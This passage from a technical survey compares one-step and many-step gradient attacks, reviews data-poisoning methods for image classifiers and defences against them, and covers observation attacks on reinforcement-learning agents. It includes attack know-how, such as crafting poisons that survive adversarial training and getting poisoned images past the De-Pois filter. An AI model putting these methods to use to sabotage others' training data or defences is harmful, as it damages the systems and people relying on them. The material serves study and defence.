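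More generally, if the slope starts at s and falls by c per level, the peak lies s/c levels away, and any step longer than 2s/c leaves the loss below its starting value. In the example, those distances are four and eight levels. An attacker with a budget of four levels or fewer could do no better than FGSM, so a single step can work well at a small budget but fail against the same model at a larger one. With many features, moving one can also change the gradient entries of the others, so a sign that was right at the clean input may be wrong once the other features have moved.

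The gradient at the starting point can also give the attacker no useful direction, because the loss may be flat around the clean input, or dip slightly, before rising steeply further out. Small steps from the same point can get stuck there too, which is one reason to start PGD from several random points. Even then, PGD finds a nearby peak in the loss, which may not be the highest within the budget.

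### Step counts in poisoning

Fowl and colleagues compared several attacks for making error-maximising poisons for CIFAR-10, all with a budget of 8/255. The table shows the clean test accuracy of five kinds of network trained on the poisoned data, so lower figures mean stronger poisons.

| Attack | ResNet-18 | VGG19 | GoogLeNet | DenseNet-121 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.35% | 65.32% | 47.50% | 59.44% | 74.77% |
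| Carlini–Wagner | 48.40% | 59.82% | 19.25% | 43.40% | 45.62% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 16.53% | 25.10% | 18.51% | 18.91% | 15.29% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 9.87% | 16.06% | 11.66% | 13.42% | 10.38% |
| PGD, 250 steps | 6.25% | 10.98% | 7.03% | 7.16% | 6.11% |

Going from one step to 50 lowers the ResNet-18's accuracy by about 60 points, but the next 200 steps lower it by only another ten. The choice of optimiser makes little difference, since signed Adam leaves the ResNet-18 at 6.17% accuracy.

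The Carlini–Wagner result is probably due to the loss rather than the number of steps. Fowl and colleagues also list this loss among their crafting objectives, with PGD as the default optimiser. It compares the score of the correct class with the highest score among the others, and in its common form it stops changing once the wrong class leads by a set margin. Cross-entropy keeps rising after that point, so it may leave stronger features of the wrong class in the image.

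### Fooling a network and poisoning one

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues concluded that a better evasion attack does not necessarily make a better poison, contrary to what the step counts suggest. They tested this in their study of how quickly networks learn different poisons. In their results table, the "victim networks" columns give the share of poisoned images that each of four networks trained on clean images misclassifies, which measures how well the perturbations transfer as an evasion attack. The accuracy figures come from a different network, a ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned images. "Peak" is its highest clean test accuracy at any point in 100 passes through the data, and "final" is its accuracy at the end.

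| Poison | Crafted on | Share of images misclassified, average of four networks | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | ResNet-50 | 17.34% | 83.43% | 61.84% |
| PGD, 100 steps | ResNet-50 | 80.26% | 45.02% | 11.59% |
| PGD, 250 steps | ResNet-18 | 91.70% | 57.30% | 8.15% |
| Momentum, 10 steps | ResNet-18 | 33.63% | 71.18% | 25.27% |
| Momentum, 100 steps | ResNet-18 | 41.46% | 69.05% | 14.58% |
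| Momentum, 250 steps | ResNet-18 | 38.12% | 70.20% | 12.36% |
| Class-wise random noise | None | 12.14% | 66.58% | 11.64% |

The momentum attack is a variant of iterated FGSM. A poison does not need to fool other people's networks, and random noise is the clearest example. It fooled fewer clean networks than any other poison in the table, yet its final accuracy is about the same as that of 100-step PGD. By contrast, the recolouring attacks described earlier made up to 91% of the clean networks' predictions wrong but left at least 80% accuracy. Across the ten poisons for which Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured transfer, the rank correlation between the share misclassified and the final accuracy is only 0.02.

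Among the six PGD and momentum poisons, however, that correlation is −0.94. These attacks share a norm, a budget and a class-targeted objective, and the ones that fooled clean networks more often almost always led to lower accuracy. Evasion strength therefore seems to predict poisoning strength well within this family of attacks but poorly between families. This fits the shortcut account, because strengthening a class-targeted attack also strengthens the pattern that predicts the label.

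The main exception within the family is that 250 steps gave a higher peak accuracy than 100. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues take this as evidence that more steps do not help, but the two poisons were also crafted on different networks, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the steps from that of the network. Fowl and colleagues found that the crafting network can matter, with 250-step poisons leaving a ResNet-18 at 9.71% accuracy when crafted on a ResNet-50 and 6.25% when crafted on a ResNet-18.

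The ten-step PGD poison may also be weak because its perturbations are smaller. If the step length is fixed, a short run may end before the perturbation reaches the edge of its budget, so comparing step counts also partly compares perturbation sizes.

### What the poisoner pays

FGSM on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 requires 50,000 gradient evaluations, one per image. PGD with 250 steps requires 12.5 million. A victim who trains for 100 passes over the data computes 5 million, so a poisoner using PGD does about two and a half times as much gradient work as the victim.

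Taking many gradient steps is practical for a poisoner. Fowl and colleagues estimate that a typical CIFAR-10 run, including training the crafting network, takes about six hours on four graphics processors. Using an already trained network and only one random start cuts this to about an eighth. The poisoner does this computation once, before releasing the data, and has no deadline. The poisoner therefore has little reason to use FGSM, which leaves the victim's accuracy 70 points higher than the many-step attack does.

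An attacker poisoning live data has less time to compute perturbations. The attack on data streams by Pang and colleagues takes 100 PGD steps on every batch, each with a second round of backpropagation, while the victim computes one gradient to update its parameters. The attacker would have to finish all the steps before the victim trained on the batch, or find a way to delay the training.

### One step or ten against an agent

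The results for agents are far less consistent. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), a benchmark for attacks and defences, tested FGSM and ten-step PGD on two simulated tasks. The agents had to land a spacecraft using observations of eight numbers, or drive on a highway using observations of 25 numbers. They used DQN, PPO or SAC (an actor-critic algorithm that chooses continuous actions here).

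Mohan and colleagues measured the return at five budgets from 0 to 0.05, with 120 episodes at each. They then computed the area under the curve of return against ε and divided it by the area for an agent that nobody attacks. A value of 1 therefore means no damage, and lower values mean more:

| Task | Agent | FGSM | PGD, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lander | DQN | 0.793 | 0.848 |
| Lander | PPO | 1.282 | 1.428 |
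| Lander | SAC | 0.967 | 0.590 |
| Highway | DQN | 0.969 | 0.989 |
| Highway | PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Highway | SAC | 1.002 | 1.004 |

Only two rows are useful for judging the attacks. FGSM did more damage than PGD to the DQN lander, while PGD did much more than FGSM to the SAC lander. The highway agents lost almost nothing under either attack. The PPO lander was little better than a random policy even before the attacks, and the perturbations happened to help it.

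The DQN result may come from the benchmark's settings. Its PGD takes ten steps of ε/10, so a feature that starts at its clean value reaches the edge of the budget only if its gradient entry keeps the same sign throughout. A single reversal leaves it at 0.8ε or less, whereas FGSM always moves it the full ε. Other implementations take steps that total more than ε, such as the 100 steps of 2ε/100 used by Pang and colleagues. The SAC result is harder to interpret because the benchmark uses an ℓ2 limit for continuous actions and an ℓ∞ limit for the rest.

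Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, provide many more direct comparisons. They attacked DQN, PPO and A2C agents (A2C is a close relative of A3C) on four Atari games, using the same objective and budget for one step and for ten. The perturbations had an ℓ2 limit, so "FGSM" here is the one-step attack suited to that norm. The table gives average returns for the DQN agents under two objectives:

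| Game | No attack | Best action, one step | Best action, ten steps | Two-stage, one step | Two-stage, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qbert | 9,402.1 | 275.0 | 210.0 | 193.8 | 13.8 |
| Pong | 20.5 | −20.6 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 |
| Space Invaders | 509.0 | 79.5 | 171.8 | 47.0 | 0.0 |
| BeamRider | 2,251.5 | 189.2 | 211.2 | 308.0 | 6.6 |

"Best action" refers to Huang and colleagues' objective, as before. In the two-stage attack, the attacker first trains a policy to earn as little reward as possible, then perturbs each frame to bring the victim's action probabilities close to that policy's.

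There are 40 such pairs across all agents, games and objectives. Ten steps produced the lower return in 18 of them and one step in 17, with five ties. Each figure averages only five episodes, so many of the differences could be noise, but the totals show no general advantage for PGD.

This makes sense for an objective that is only loosely connected to the return. If any wrong action will do, one step is often enough to induce one, and nine more steps make the agent more confident in that action. The two-stage attack needs a particular action at each frame, so precision should matter more. This was true for the DQN agents, whose returns fell almost to zero under the ten-step version. But on Qbert, the A2C agent kept 301.0 points under the ten-step version and only 47.0 under the one-step version.

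Two other studies favour PGD. In *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), PGD received the higher attack score in 12 of 15 comparisons with FGSM, often by a small margin. *PGN* (2023) reports that FGSM reduced an agent's score on Ms. Pac-Man from 2,155 to 519, and PGD reduced it to 222. PGD also did better on Space Invaders and Qbert, and the two tied on Pong. But according to the paper's signal-to-noise ratios, PGD also distorted the frames more on the three games where it did better, so the extra steps may not fully explain its advantage.

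The robot-arm experiments of Trinh and colleagues showed a much wider gap for OpenVLA-OFT at a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. Budgets in the Atari comparison ranged from only 0.001 to 0.014. The larger budget is a plausible explanation for the wider gap, because the loss can curve more within it, as in the one-feature example. However, the policies and norms also differed, so the budget may not be the cause.

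### The time between frames

The time between observations limits how many steps an attacker can take against a running agent. In Behzadan and Munir's Pong experiment, the game supplied a screen every 125 milliseconds (8 Hz). To fit 10 PGD steps into that interval, an attacker could spend at most 12.5 milliseconds on each, and 250 steps would leave at most 0.5 milliseconds for each. Behzadan and Munir note that the attacker must work faster than the agent samples its environment, delay the observation, or predict the next state and prepare for it.

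Faster control leaves less time to compute an attack. With the timings given earlier for the simulated Walker2d robot, about 25 PGD steps would fit in the time available if each takes as long as one FGSM step. A 250-step attack would need ten times as long as that, although it would fit between the screens of the slow Pong game.

The Atari agents in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* use frame-skipping, choosing an action only every few frames and repeating it in between, which gives the attacker extra time. An attacker who is still too slow can reuse a perturbation over several frames, as Kos and Song did, or prepare one in advance. Since ten steps often do no more damage to an Atari agent than one, FGSM is a more reasonable choice here than in poisoning.

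### Catastrophic overfitting

The amount of computation PGD requires also matters to defenders. In adversarial training with ten-step PGD, each update requires eleven gradients, ten for the attack and one for the parameters. With FGSM, each update requires only two. Many researchers therefore train with a single step, but this exposes the model to an unusual failure.

*Fast is better than free* (2020) named this failure catastrophic overfitting. A model trained on FGSM examples becomes reasonably robust against both FGSM and PGD, and then its accuracy under PGD suddenly falls to about zero. In one run reported in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), accuracy under ten-step PGD dropped from 45% to 0.5% in one pass through the data. The model still resisted FGSM, so nothing in the training loop revealed the problem.

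Accuracy under FGSM rises during catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) observed a jump at around the thirteenth pass, just as accuracy under PGD collapsed. The jump appeared on test images as well as training images, so the model had overfitted to the weaker attack rather than memorised its training images. The sudden collapse also distinguishes this failure from ordinary robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack declines gradually (*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, 2025).

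The one-feature loss from the beginning of this section shows how a model can pass one test and fail the other. FGSM training checks the loss only at the end of the full step of eight levels, where it is a harmless 0.2, and misses the loss of 1.8 at the fourth level. A model can therefore satisfy the training objective by giving the loss this shape, without becoming robust at the points in between.

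The sign operation may contribute. In *ZeroGrad*, Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021) argue that small gradient entries are a key factor. FGSM moves a feature by the full ε even if its gradient entry is almost zero, and the sign of such an entry may easily reverse within that distance. They propose setting the smallest entries to zero before taking the step.

A more recent explanation links the failure to poisoning. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) treats catastrophic overfitting, backdoors and unlearnable examples as cases of a network overfitting to a trigger. An FGSM perturbation depends on the correct label, so a network that learns to read the label from the perturbation will do very well on FGSM examples but learn little about resisting other perturbations. This would explain the jump in accuracy under FGSM.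 The explanation is also consistent with a method listed in *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) that reduces catastrophic overfitting by removing label information during training.

Starting the FGSM step from a random point helps, but does not always prevent collapse. *Fast is better than free* still found a complete collapse with a budget of 8/255 when the step was longer than 11/255. The step can be longer than the budget because the projection brings the result back inside. In *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021), plain FGSM training collapsed after about 30 passes and a faster variant after about 180, so a short training run might have missed the second failure. *SORA* (2026) describes other remedies, including stronger random noise, step sizes that adapt during training, and a penalty that encourages gradients within the budget to point the same way. The penalty addresses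 the curvature directly, since a single step relies on aligned gradients.

This failure is simpler to detect than to prevent. *Fast is better than free* recommends occasionally running PGD on a small batch of training images and stopping training when accuracy under that attack suddenly drops. This adds little computation because PGD doesn't run at every update.

Because catastrophic overfitting is possible, the low error rate of Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained network on FGSM examples cannot show how it would have done against PGD. If FGSM fools a model, the model is vulnerable within the perturbation budget, but a failed attack rules out only the one perturbation it tried. A stronger test runs FGSM and also PGD from several random starts, and counts an input as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack.

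## Defending training data

Researchers developed adversarial training to protect models from perturbed inputs, but it also helps models learn from perturbed training data. Other defences remove the perturbation before training or test the dataset for signs of poisoning.

### Why adversarial training works on poisoned data

Suppose a poisoner releases x̂ᵢ = xᵢ + ηᵢ in place of each clean image xᵢ, with ‖ηᵢ‖ ≤ ε. The trainer never sees xᵢ, but it must lie within ε of x̂ᵢ. Adversarial training with radius ρ minimises

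Σᵢ max J(θ, x̂ᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ), where each maximum is over δᵢ with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ρ.

If ρ is at least ε, one permitted choice is δᵢ = −ηᵢ, which restores the clean image. The maximum cannot be lower than the loss at any permitted choice, so

J(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) ≤ max J(θ, x̂ᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

for every image and all parameters θ. Adding up these inequalities shows that the robust loss on the poisoned data is an upper bound on the ordinary loss on the clean data. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, proved this result for data distributions. It holds for any norm and any method of choosing the perturbations, even if the poisoner knows about the defence.

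A poison can still do harm by making the robust problem harder, because the bound does not guarantee that the robust loss will be low. The bound also requires the true maximum loss, which PGD only approximates. After catastrophic overfitting, for example, the training loss is far below that maximum, so the bound no longer applies. Finally, the bound covers only the average loss over the data, and targeted poisoning can make a model misclassify one chosen image with almost no effect on that average.

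Tao and colleagues use a simplified problem with two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, to show how the defence changes what a model learns. Each example has one strong feature with mean y and many weak features with mean 0.01y, all with a standard deviation of 1. With 40,000 weak features, the best classifier classifies 98.7% of examples correctly. A poisoner with ε = 0.02 can move every weak mean to −0.01y. The best classifier for the poisoned data relies on the reversed features and classifies only 9.0% of clean examples correctly.

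Adversarial training with ρ = 0.02 ignores any feature whose mean is within 0.02 of zero, because a perturbation could reverse its sign. The robust classifier therefore uses only the strong feature and reaches 84.1% accuracy on clean examples. This recovers most of what was lost, but the classifier does not use weak features that were useful in the clean data.

### What the defence costs

Tao and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. They trained ResNet-18 networks on several kinds of poisoned data, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 for both sides. The table shows accuracy on clean test images:

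| Training data | Ordinary training | Training with random noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.62% | 94.26% | 85.18% |
| DeepConfuse | 15.76% | 17.10% | 82.84% |
| Class-targeted error-maximising noise | 15.70% | 17.32% | 84.18% |
| Error-minimising noise from a trained network | 61.35% | 63.36% | 86.74% |
| Class-wise random noise | 10.12% | 27.56% | 84.57% |

Adversarial training did almost as well on the poisoned data as on clean data, and slightly better in one case. Random noise of the same size helped little, so the direction of the trainer's perturbations matters. The main drawback is that a trainer who used the defence on clean data would lose more than nine points of accuracy for no benefit. FAT, a variant of adversarial training, reduced this loss to about seven points.

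A smaller radius reduces accuracy less but gives up the guarantee. Against poisons with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, Tao and colleagues found that the best training radius was about 0.25 for noise computed separately for each image and about 0.4 for optimised noise shared by a class. For random noise shared by a class, a radius of about 0.1 was enough.

In *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, Zhu and colleagues varied the radius against error-minimising noise with a budget of 8/255. Accuracy was 10.13% with a radius of 2/255, rose to 76.53% at 6/255, and fell to 67.23% at 12/255. These figures are lower than those of Tao and colleagues because Zhu and colleagues used no data augmentation.

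The region that adversarial training protects must also have the right shape. Tao and colleagues studied images made by placing an MNIST digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. Both parts predict the label, but an ordinary network learns only the digit, an easier shortcut. When the researchers randomised the digits in the test images, a VGG-16 network's accuracy was 49.1%, about chance. With adversarial training that let every pixel change by up to 0.3, accuracy was 51.6%. It rose to 91.2% when the training let the digit's pixels change completely and kept the photograph fixed. The trainer must know where the shortcut is for this to work, and a poisoner would not reveal it.

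### Poisons that resist adversarial training

Error-minimising noise lowers the loss on each released image, but the trainer's own perturbations can raise it again. Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, therefore look for noise that keeps the loss low even after those perturbations:

minimise over θ the sum Σᵢ min max J(θ, xᵢ + ηᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ), with the minimum over ‖ηᵢ‖ ≤ ε and the maximum over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ρ.

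To update the noise, the poisoner first runs PGD to find the most harmful δᵢ, then holds it fixed and takes a sign step on ηᵢ that lowers the loss. Ordinary data augmentation easily defeated noise made this way, so Fu and colleagues average the gradient over several random transformations of each image. They also point out that ε must be larger than ρ. Otherwise the trainer could choose δᵢ = −ηᵢ, and the inner maximum would never fall below the loss on the clean image. This is the argument behind Tao and colleagues' bound, from the poisoner's side.

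Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Unlearnable Example*, found that the adversarial step matters for training the surrogate model but is counterproductive when updating the noise. They replaced it in the noise update with random perturbations, which cut the time to poison CIFAR-10 from 22 hours to six. The next table gives clean test accuracy after adversarial training at different radii, with a poison budget of 8/255:

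| Training data | No adversarial training | ρ = 1/255 | ρ = 2/255 | ρ = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.66% | 93.74% | 92.37% | 89.51% |
| Error-minimising | 13.20% | 22.08% | 71.43% | 88.62% |
| Class-targeted error-maximising | 22.51% | 92.16% | 90.53% | 88.02% |
| Fu and colleagues' robust noise | 15.18% | 14.28% | 25.41% | 48.16% |
| Liu and colleagues' stable noise | 13.0% | 12.16% | 11.49% | 31.92% |

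The robust poisons clearly withstand adversarial training better than the older ones, but the largest radius in this comparison is half the poison budget, and the trainer has no guarantee at that radius. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, adversarial training raised accuracy on Fu and colleagues' noise from 25.30% to 81.06%, probably because the radius was larger. On the first 100 classes of ImageNet, a radius of 4/255 already lowers accuracy on clean data from 80.66% to 66.62%, so a trainer may be reluctant to use a larger one.

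Zhu and colleagues also proved that a poisoner with a large enough budget can always leave a linear shortcut in the training data. In the two-class case, suppose that a linear model with weights w and constant b already classifies every poisoned image correctly, so yᵢ(w · x̂ᵢ + b) > 0. The poisoner then adds ρyᵢ · sign(w) to each image. This raises the margin by ρ‖w‖₁, which is the most that the trainer's perturbation can lower it. The model therefore still separates the classes after any perturbation the trainer can make.

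The poisoner needs a larger budget for this, equal to the original one plus ρ. Class-wise patterns of 8/255 make CIFAR-10 almost perfectly separable, so a budget of 16/255 should be about enough to preserve the shortcut at a training radius of 8/255. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which adversarial training failed at those values. However, the proof shows only that a shortcut exists, and experiments are needed to determine whether a deep network will rely on it.

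A second theorem states that a poison budget of four times ρ is enough, provided the images have sufficiently many features. As confirmation, Zhu and colleagues report that adversarial training with ρ = 2/255 fails against poisons of 8/255. But at that radius, for a dataset with as many images and classes as CIFAR-10, the theorem requires about 1.8 million values per image, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. The theorem therefore does not explain the experiment's result, although the result is consistent with the factor of four.

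### Removing the perturbation

A trainer can also change the images before training the network on them. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023) uses simple compression, such as JPEG or conversion to greyscale, and reports that 12 poisoning methods were vulnerable to it. The paper argues that researchers should stop assuming no practical countermeasure exists.

Greyscale conversion replaces a pixel's three colour values with a weighted sum, commonly 0.299 of red, 0.587 of green and 0.114 of blue. A poison that raises red by eight levels and lowers green by four changes this sum by only 0.04 of a level, so the perturbation almost vanishes while the outline of the object remains. The conversion is much less effective against a poison that makes all three colours brighter or darker together. JPEG compression discards fine detail within blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, which removes many faint, rapidly varying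 patterns. The two methods remove different kinds of perturbation, so the better choice depends on the poison.

Strong data augmentation makes the shortcut unreliable. Zhu and colleagues randomly cropped, resized and flipped images, shifted their colours and turned some of them grey. They also added adversarial noise. To generate it, they adversarially trained a two-layer network on the poisoned data and used PGD to perturb each image against that network. They then trained the main network on the perturbed images. A small network learns mainly the simple patterns, so perturbations that raise its loss should counteract the poison without damaging much of the image's content. Generating the noise this way was more than three times faster than with a ResNet-18.

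Their comparison includes UEraser, which uses adversarially chosen augmentations. The table shows clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10. "Patches" are blocks of uniform noise shared by a class, and EntF is a poison that other researchers designed against adversarial training.

| Poison | No defence | Adversarial training | Compression | UEraser | Strong augmentation | Augmentation and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
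| Patches | 19.86% | 85.78% | 67.11% | 82.66% | 77.20% | 93.51% |
| Error-minimising | 10.09% | 84.00% | 85.24% | 86.37% | 75.62% | 88.01% |
| Error-maximising | 7.19% | 84.75% | 84.36% | 47.46% | 56.96% | 61.19% |
| Robust error-minimising | 25.30% | 81.06% | 83.84% | 78.39% | 79.21% | 79.28% |
| Autoregressive | 17.18% | 85.25% | 85.11% | 87.21% | 75.81% | 80.20% |
| EntF | 83.10% | 73.61% | 77.02% | 87.40% | 90.84% | 88.17% |

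Compression was the weakest defence against the patches, probably because a uniform patch changes the average brightness of a whole block, which JPEG preserves better than fine detail. Error-maximising noise was the hardest to remove with augmentation. Its patterns resemble real features of other classes, so a transformation that keeps the real features usable is likely to keep the false ones too.

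Adversarial training reached an accuracy about ten points lower on EntF than on most of the other poisons, while ordinary training on EntF reached 83.10%. A trainer who used adversarial training as a precaution against EntF would therefore do worse than one who used ordinary training. This does not contradict the bound, because a poison can keep the robust loss high.

Projection targets linear shortcuts directly. Yu and colleagues had shown that many poisons are almost linearly separable, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, in their study of what networks learn from unlearnable data, proposed removing the separating directions. The trainer fits a linear model to the poisoned images and takes its weight vector w for each class. With a single vector, the cleaned image is

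x − (w · x / ‖w‖₂²) w.

This removes the image's component along w. With ten classes, the trainer first makes the weight vectors perpendicular and then removes the component along each one. A CIFAR-10 image loses at most ten of its 3,072 dimensions, so most of its content remains. In the earlier example with two classes and a pattern of random signs, projection along the pattern would remove the poison completely. Autoregressive noise should survive much better, because a linear model cannot fit it well and the model's weights do not capture the pattern.

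Purification uses a second network to rebuild each image. An autoencoder compresses the image into a short code and reconstructs it from that code, losing details that do not fit. But if the autoencoder learns from poisoned images, it may keep a pattern that a whole class shares, because such a pattern takes little space to store. Diffusion purification adds random noise to the image and then removes it with a model trained to generate clean images. Tao and colleagues found that random noise within the poison budget does little by itself, so the method needs more noise than that and a model that can restore the real content. Training that model requires suitable clean images.

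### Detecting a poisoned dataset

A trainer who splits a poisoned dataset into training and validation sets will probably notice nothing wrong. In one of Zhu and colleagues' experiments, a network trained on error-minimising data correctly classified 99.99% of the poisoned validation images but only 10.02% of clean ones. Testing the network on a small set of trusted images would reveal the problem.

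Zhu and colleagues also propose two tests that require no clean data. The first trains a linear or two-layer network on the dataset and flags the dataset if the network classifies more than 70% of the training images correctly. These networks cannot fit clean CIFAR-10 that well, but they can fit most poisoned datasets. A three-layer network would be less useful because it also fits clean data well.

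The second test lowers every pixel value by 0.5, trains a ResNet-18 on the shifted images, and checks it on unshifted images from the same dataset. The shift disrupts what the network learns from real content, while the poison's pattern remains recognisable. The table shows the accuracy that each test measured on CIFAR-10:

| Dataset | Linear network | Two-layer network | Shift of −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
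| Clean | 46.53% | 57.33% | 49.08% |
| Class-wise random | 100.0% | 99.13% | 100.0% |
| Sample-wise error-minimising | 99.99% | 99.77% | 97.85% |
| Error-maximising | 82.48% | 97.52% | 99.96% |
| Robust error-minimising | 78.49% | 99.41% | 99.10% |

The linear test was less reliable on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. It reached only 37.41% on the error-maximising data and 40.25% on the robust noise, too low to flag either. The other two tests detected both.

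The 70% threshold suits datasets that are hard for simple models. Goodfellow and colleagues' logistic regression misclassified only 1.6% of clean MNIST 3s and 7s, so the linear test would flag that data as poisoned. A trainer therefore needs to know roughly how well a simple network should do on clean data of the same kind.

Detection is also less reliable when only some of the images are poisoned. The shift test detected all five poisons that Zhu and colleagues tried when 60% of the images carried noise, but missed three of them at 40%. Partly poisoned datasets do little damage to overall accuracy anyway. However, the tests show whether a dataset is poisoned, not which images are, so they are unlikely to reveal a few people who have perturbed their own photographs.

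Density and feature tests measure how far each image, or a network's internal features for it, lies from other examples with the same label, and discard the outliers. This makes sense when poisoned images are a small minority, but if every image of a dog carries the same kind of noise, none stands out. Tao and colleagues add that even a perfect filter would be of little use against a fully poisoned dataset, because it would leave nothing to train on.

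Data streams need different protection because an attacker can exploit the order in which examples arrive. Tao and colleagues exclude this case from their analysis. One option is gradient clipping, which reduced the damage in Pang and colleagues' tests on federated learning.

### Fooling a learned filter

The De-Pois defence uses a neural network to filter out poisoned data. It generates more examples like those in a trusted clean dataset, then trains a critic that scores each incoming example, and rejects those that score below a threshold. The critic is differentiable, so an attacker can compute gradients through it.

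*Breaking the De-Pois Poisoning Defense* (Anani, Ghanem and Abdel Khaliq, 2022) attacked the De-Pois defense on MNIST with two FGSM steps. The first step perturbs an image so that the critic accepts it, and the second perturbs the result so that the classifier mislabels it. In the black-box version, the attackers trained copies of both networks on the originals' outputs and used the copies to compute the steps.

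De-Pois counted as successful on an image if the critic rejected it or the classifier labelled it correctly. At ε = 0.7, the white-box attack reduced the success rate to 20.77%. The critic's rejection rate was also 20.77%, so the classifier mislabelled every image the critic accepted. The black-box attack reduced the success rate to 27.14% according to the paper's results table, but to about 40% according to its text.

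A budget of 0.7 is extremely large, since pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a budget of 0.5 is already enough to turn any image into uniform grey. The formula also applies ε in each of the two steps, so a pixel can move by more than ε if the signs agree. The white-box attack reduced the success rate to below 40% at ε = 0.3, but that is still more than nine times the usual 8/255.

A single FGSM step against the classifier alone did much of the damage, reducing the success rate to 35.64% at ε = 0.7 without deliberately targeting the critic. Anani and colleagues suggest that such heavily distorted images are unlike any the critic learned to judge. The experiment shows that gradient steps can get misclassified images past a learned filter. Anani and colleagues did not report training a model on the accepted images, so the experiment does not show how much those images would harm one.

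### What remains of data protection

These defences can help a company protect its training data from sabotage, but a data collector can also use them to counteract the perturbations people add to their photographs to keep them out of a model.

Because the collector chooses last, it can try several defences and keep the one that works best on a small set of clean images. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, which included two poisons not in the table above, the best defence for each poison restored accuracy to at least 83.84%. The lowest figure was for Fu and colleagues' robust noise. A collector that would have reached about 95% on clean data still loses some accuracy, but may have a usable model.

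Protection tools can also leak information about how to reverse them. *BridgePure* (2024) argues that limited leakage is enough to break a black-box protection, whose workings the collector cannot inspect. For example, a collector could run its own photographs through a public tool, then train a network on the original and protected versions to remove the noise.

Neither the trainer nor the poisoner has a conclusive guarantee. The trainer's bound requires a radius at least as large as the poison budget and a robust loss that training can make small. The poisoner's theorems show that shortcuts can survive adversarial training, but only with larger budgets, which make the noise easier to see. The theorems also do not cover compression or purification. The 2025 proposal based on the Bayes error does not provide a conclusive guarantee either, because adversarial training recovers much of the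 accuracy on data poisoned this way.

Individual users may keep some advantage because tests on a whole dataset can miss their photographs and a collector may not bother to clean everything. But a stronger poison can protect only the photographs users release after it becomes available.

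## Defending policies

Researchers first tried to protect agents by borrowing adversarial training from image classification. They continued an agent's training while perturbing the frames it saw.

### Retraining on perturbed frames

Kos and Song trained an A3C agent on clean frames of Pong until it played at its best. They then kept training it with every frame perturbed, either by uniform random noise of up to 0.05 or 0.1, or by FGSM with ε = 0.001 or 0.005. When the agent played well again, they froze it and tested it against FGSM with ε between 0.001 and 0.01. Both kinds of retraining made the agent more resistant if the perturbations were large enough, and FGSM retraining helped even against perturbations larger than those used in training.

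Kos and Song call these results preliminary and warn that slower, optimisation-based attacks might still work. They also perturbed a single frame along the FGSM direction and a random direction, and mapped the action the agent chose at each point. Small perturbations often changed the action before retraining, and the map looked even more fragmented afterwards. At least on that frame, retraining did not make the agent's choices more stable overall.

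Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, varied how often the attack occurred. They trained DQN agents on Pong and Breakout to near their best performance, then attacked each observation with probability p, using FGSM with a budget of 0.004. The agents' returns fell and then recovered when p was 0.2 or 0.4, but did not recover during the experiment when p was 0.8 or 1.

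Behzadan and Munir then tested the agents on clean frames, which they had not done in their earlier attempt to teach an agent a losing policy. The agents that had recovered played almost as well as the original, but those trained with p at 0.8 or 1 played much worse. The heavier attacks had therefore damaged what the agents learned, as well as misleading them at each step. When FGSM perturbed every test frame, the agents trained under attack did better than the original.

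That improvement was limited. In their 2020 paper on observation attacks, Zhang and colleagues reported a rise from −21 to −5 on Pong, where a perfect score is 21. They also trained DQN agents with attacks on half of the frames and tested them with ten-step PGD at ε = 1/255, almost the same budget. The Pong agent still scored −21.

### How an attack changes the training data

Because a perturbed observation can change an agent's action, an attack during training also affects the experience the agent later collects. Suppose an agent must choose correctly ten times in a row to earn a reward, and each attack causes a mistake. If the attacker perturbs each observation with probability 0.2, the agent still earns the reward in about 11% of attempts. At a probability of 0.4, this falls to 0.6%, and at 0.8 to about one in ten million, which leaves the agent almost no successful attempts to learn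 from. In Pong and Breakout, an agent can make some mistakes and still earn rewards, but the example shows why frequent attacks can stop learning altogether.

A DQN also learns from random batches of stored steps. Behzadan and Munir suggest that an agent can adapt only after its memory contains enough perturbed steps for these batches to represent the attack. This would explain why returns kept falling for a while before recovering. Other researchers saw no recovery. *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) warns that adversarial training can degrade a DQN agent until it fails to learn the game.

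### Penalising changes in behaviour

Zhang and colleagues instead add a penalty to the training loss. The agent acts on clean observations while it learns, and the penalty measures how much its action probabilities could change if an attacker replaced each observation with another from the permitted set B(s).

The penalty comes from a bound on the damage an attack can do. Let V(s) be the expected return of a policy π from state s without an attack, and W(s), as before, the lowest that an attacker can force. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for every state s,

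V(s) − W(s) ≤ K · max D(π(· | u), π(· | x)), with the maximum over all states u and all x in B(u),

where K = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R_max.

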